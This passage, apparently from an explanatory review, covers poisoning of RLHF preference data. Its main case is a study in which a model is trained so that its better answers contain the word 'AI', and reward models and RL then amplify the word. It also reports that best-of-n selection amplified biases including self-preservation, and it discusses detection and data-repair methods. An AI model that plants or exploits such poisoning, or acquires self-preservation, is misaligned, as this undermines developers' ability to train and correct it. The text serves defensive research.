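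To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter language model so that its better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Only the chosen answer contained the word in 41.2 per cent of the resulting pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12 per cent. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79 per cent of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself. A survey of human labellers found nearly the same pattern in the pairs.

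In 77 per cent of comparisons between otherwise similar answers, the reward model trained on these pairs gave the higher score to the answer with the word. After reinforcement learning, the share of the language model's answers containing the word rose from 19 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The effect also appeared when only 5 per cent of the reward model's training pairs had this pattern and the rest came from HH-RLHF. In other experiments, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers amplified all nine biases tested, including sexism, brand promotion and a wish for self-preservation.

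Influence scores could show which target pairs a training pair helps and which it harms. In a small linear example, suppose the reward gives a weight $a$ to quality and $b$ to the word, and the chosen response in every training pair is one unit ahead on both. The labels then constrain only $a+b$. With the same penalty on both weights, training makes them equal, so half of each margin comes from the word. The training pairs are harmful to a target pair that favours the answer without the word when quality is equal, but helpful to one that favours the better answer when neither contains the word.

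Flipping the labels would teach the reward model to prefer worse answers, and deleting the pairs would discard useful evidence about quality. Adding pairs in which the better answer does not contain the word would work better. With an equal number of these, the best value of $b$ is zero and $a$ remains positive. The influence scores would help the developer see which features to separate, but only after someone had thought to include the word in a target set.

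Hahm and colleagues tried to detect the problem from the language model's answers instead. They sampled 512 answers to each prompt and checked whether the answers formed two distinct groups with different rewards. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was the trigger the researchers had used, which is promising for blind scanning. However, the method identified affected prompts with an AUC of only 0.74 and a false positive rate of 56 per cent. It also does not show which training pairs are responsible.

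Cleaning the preference data would not always solve the problem either. Four public reward models that did not favour the word still led to more answers containing it, because they correctly gave higher rewards to the better answers. The researchers deliberately trained the language model to behave this way, and they say it is still an open question whether alignment tampering arises in ordinary training.

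### Repairing the data after a partial search

Finding half the poisoned examples may help little if the developer only deletes them. In Epifano's experiment, 28.5 per cent of the model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on the full mixture. Deleting a quarter of the poisoned examples lowered this to 26.8 per cent, and deleting half lowered it to 26.3 per cent. Replacing the same examples with correct answers lowered it to 19.5 and 14.1 per cent respectively. Apparently the remaining bad answers were enough to teach the behaviour, and the correct answers counteracted it.

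For preference data, one way to oppose the behaviour is to flip the labels. Epifano cites a 2026 study by Xiao and Aranguri of preference data for OLMo 2, an open language model. Flipping the labels of the top-ranked pairs reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting those pairs did in their largest intervention, but not in the two smaller ones. Flipping would be a mistake where the attacker's answer was actually better. The closest equivalent to Epifano's corrections would be a new pair for the same prompt, whose chosen response is a good answer without the planted behaviour.

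Developers can also limit the damage without finding any poisoned pairs. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used a clean reward model to rank a poisoned language model's answers, the reward model chose few of the attacker's answers until they made up most of those available. The team therefore recommends taking reward model data and fine-tuning data from different sources. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards uses no outside preference labels, so an attacker has none to poison. This works for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but developers cannot easily write such a rule for tone or tact.
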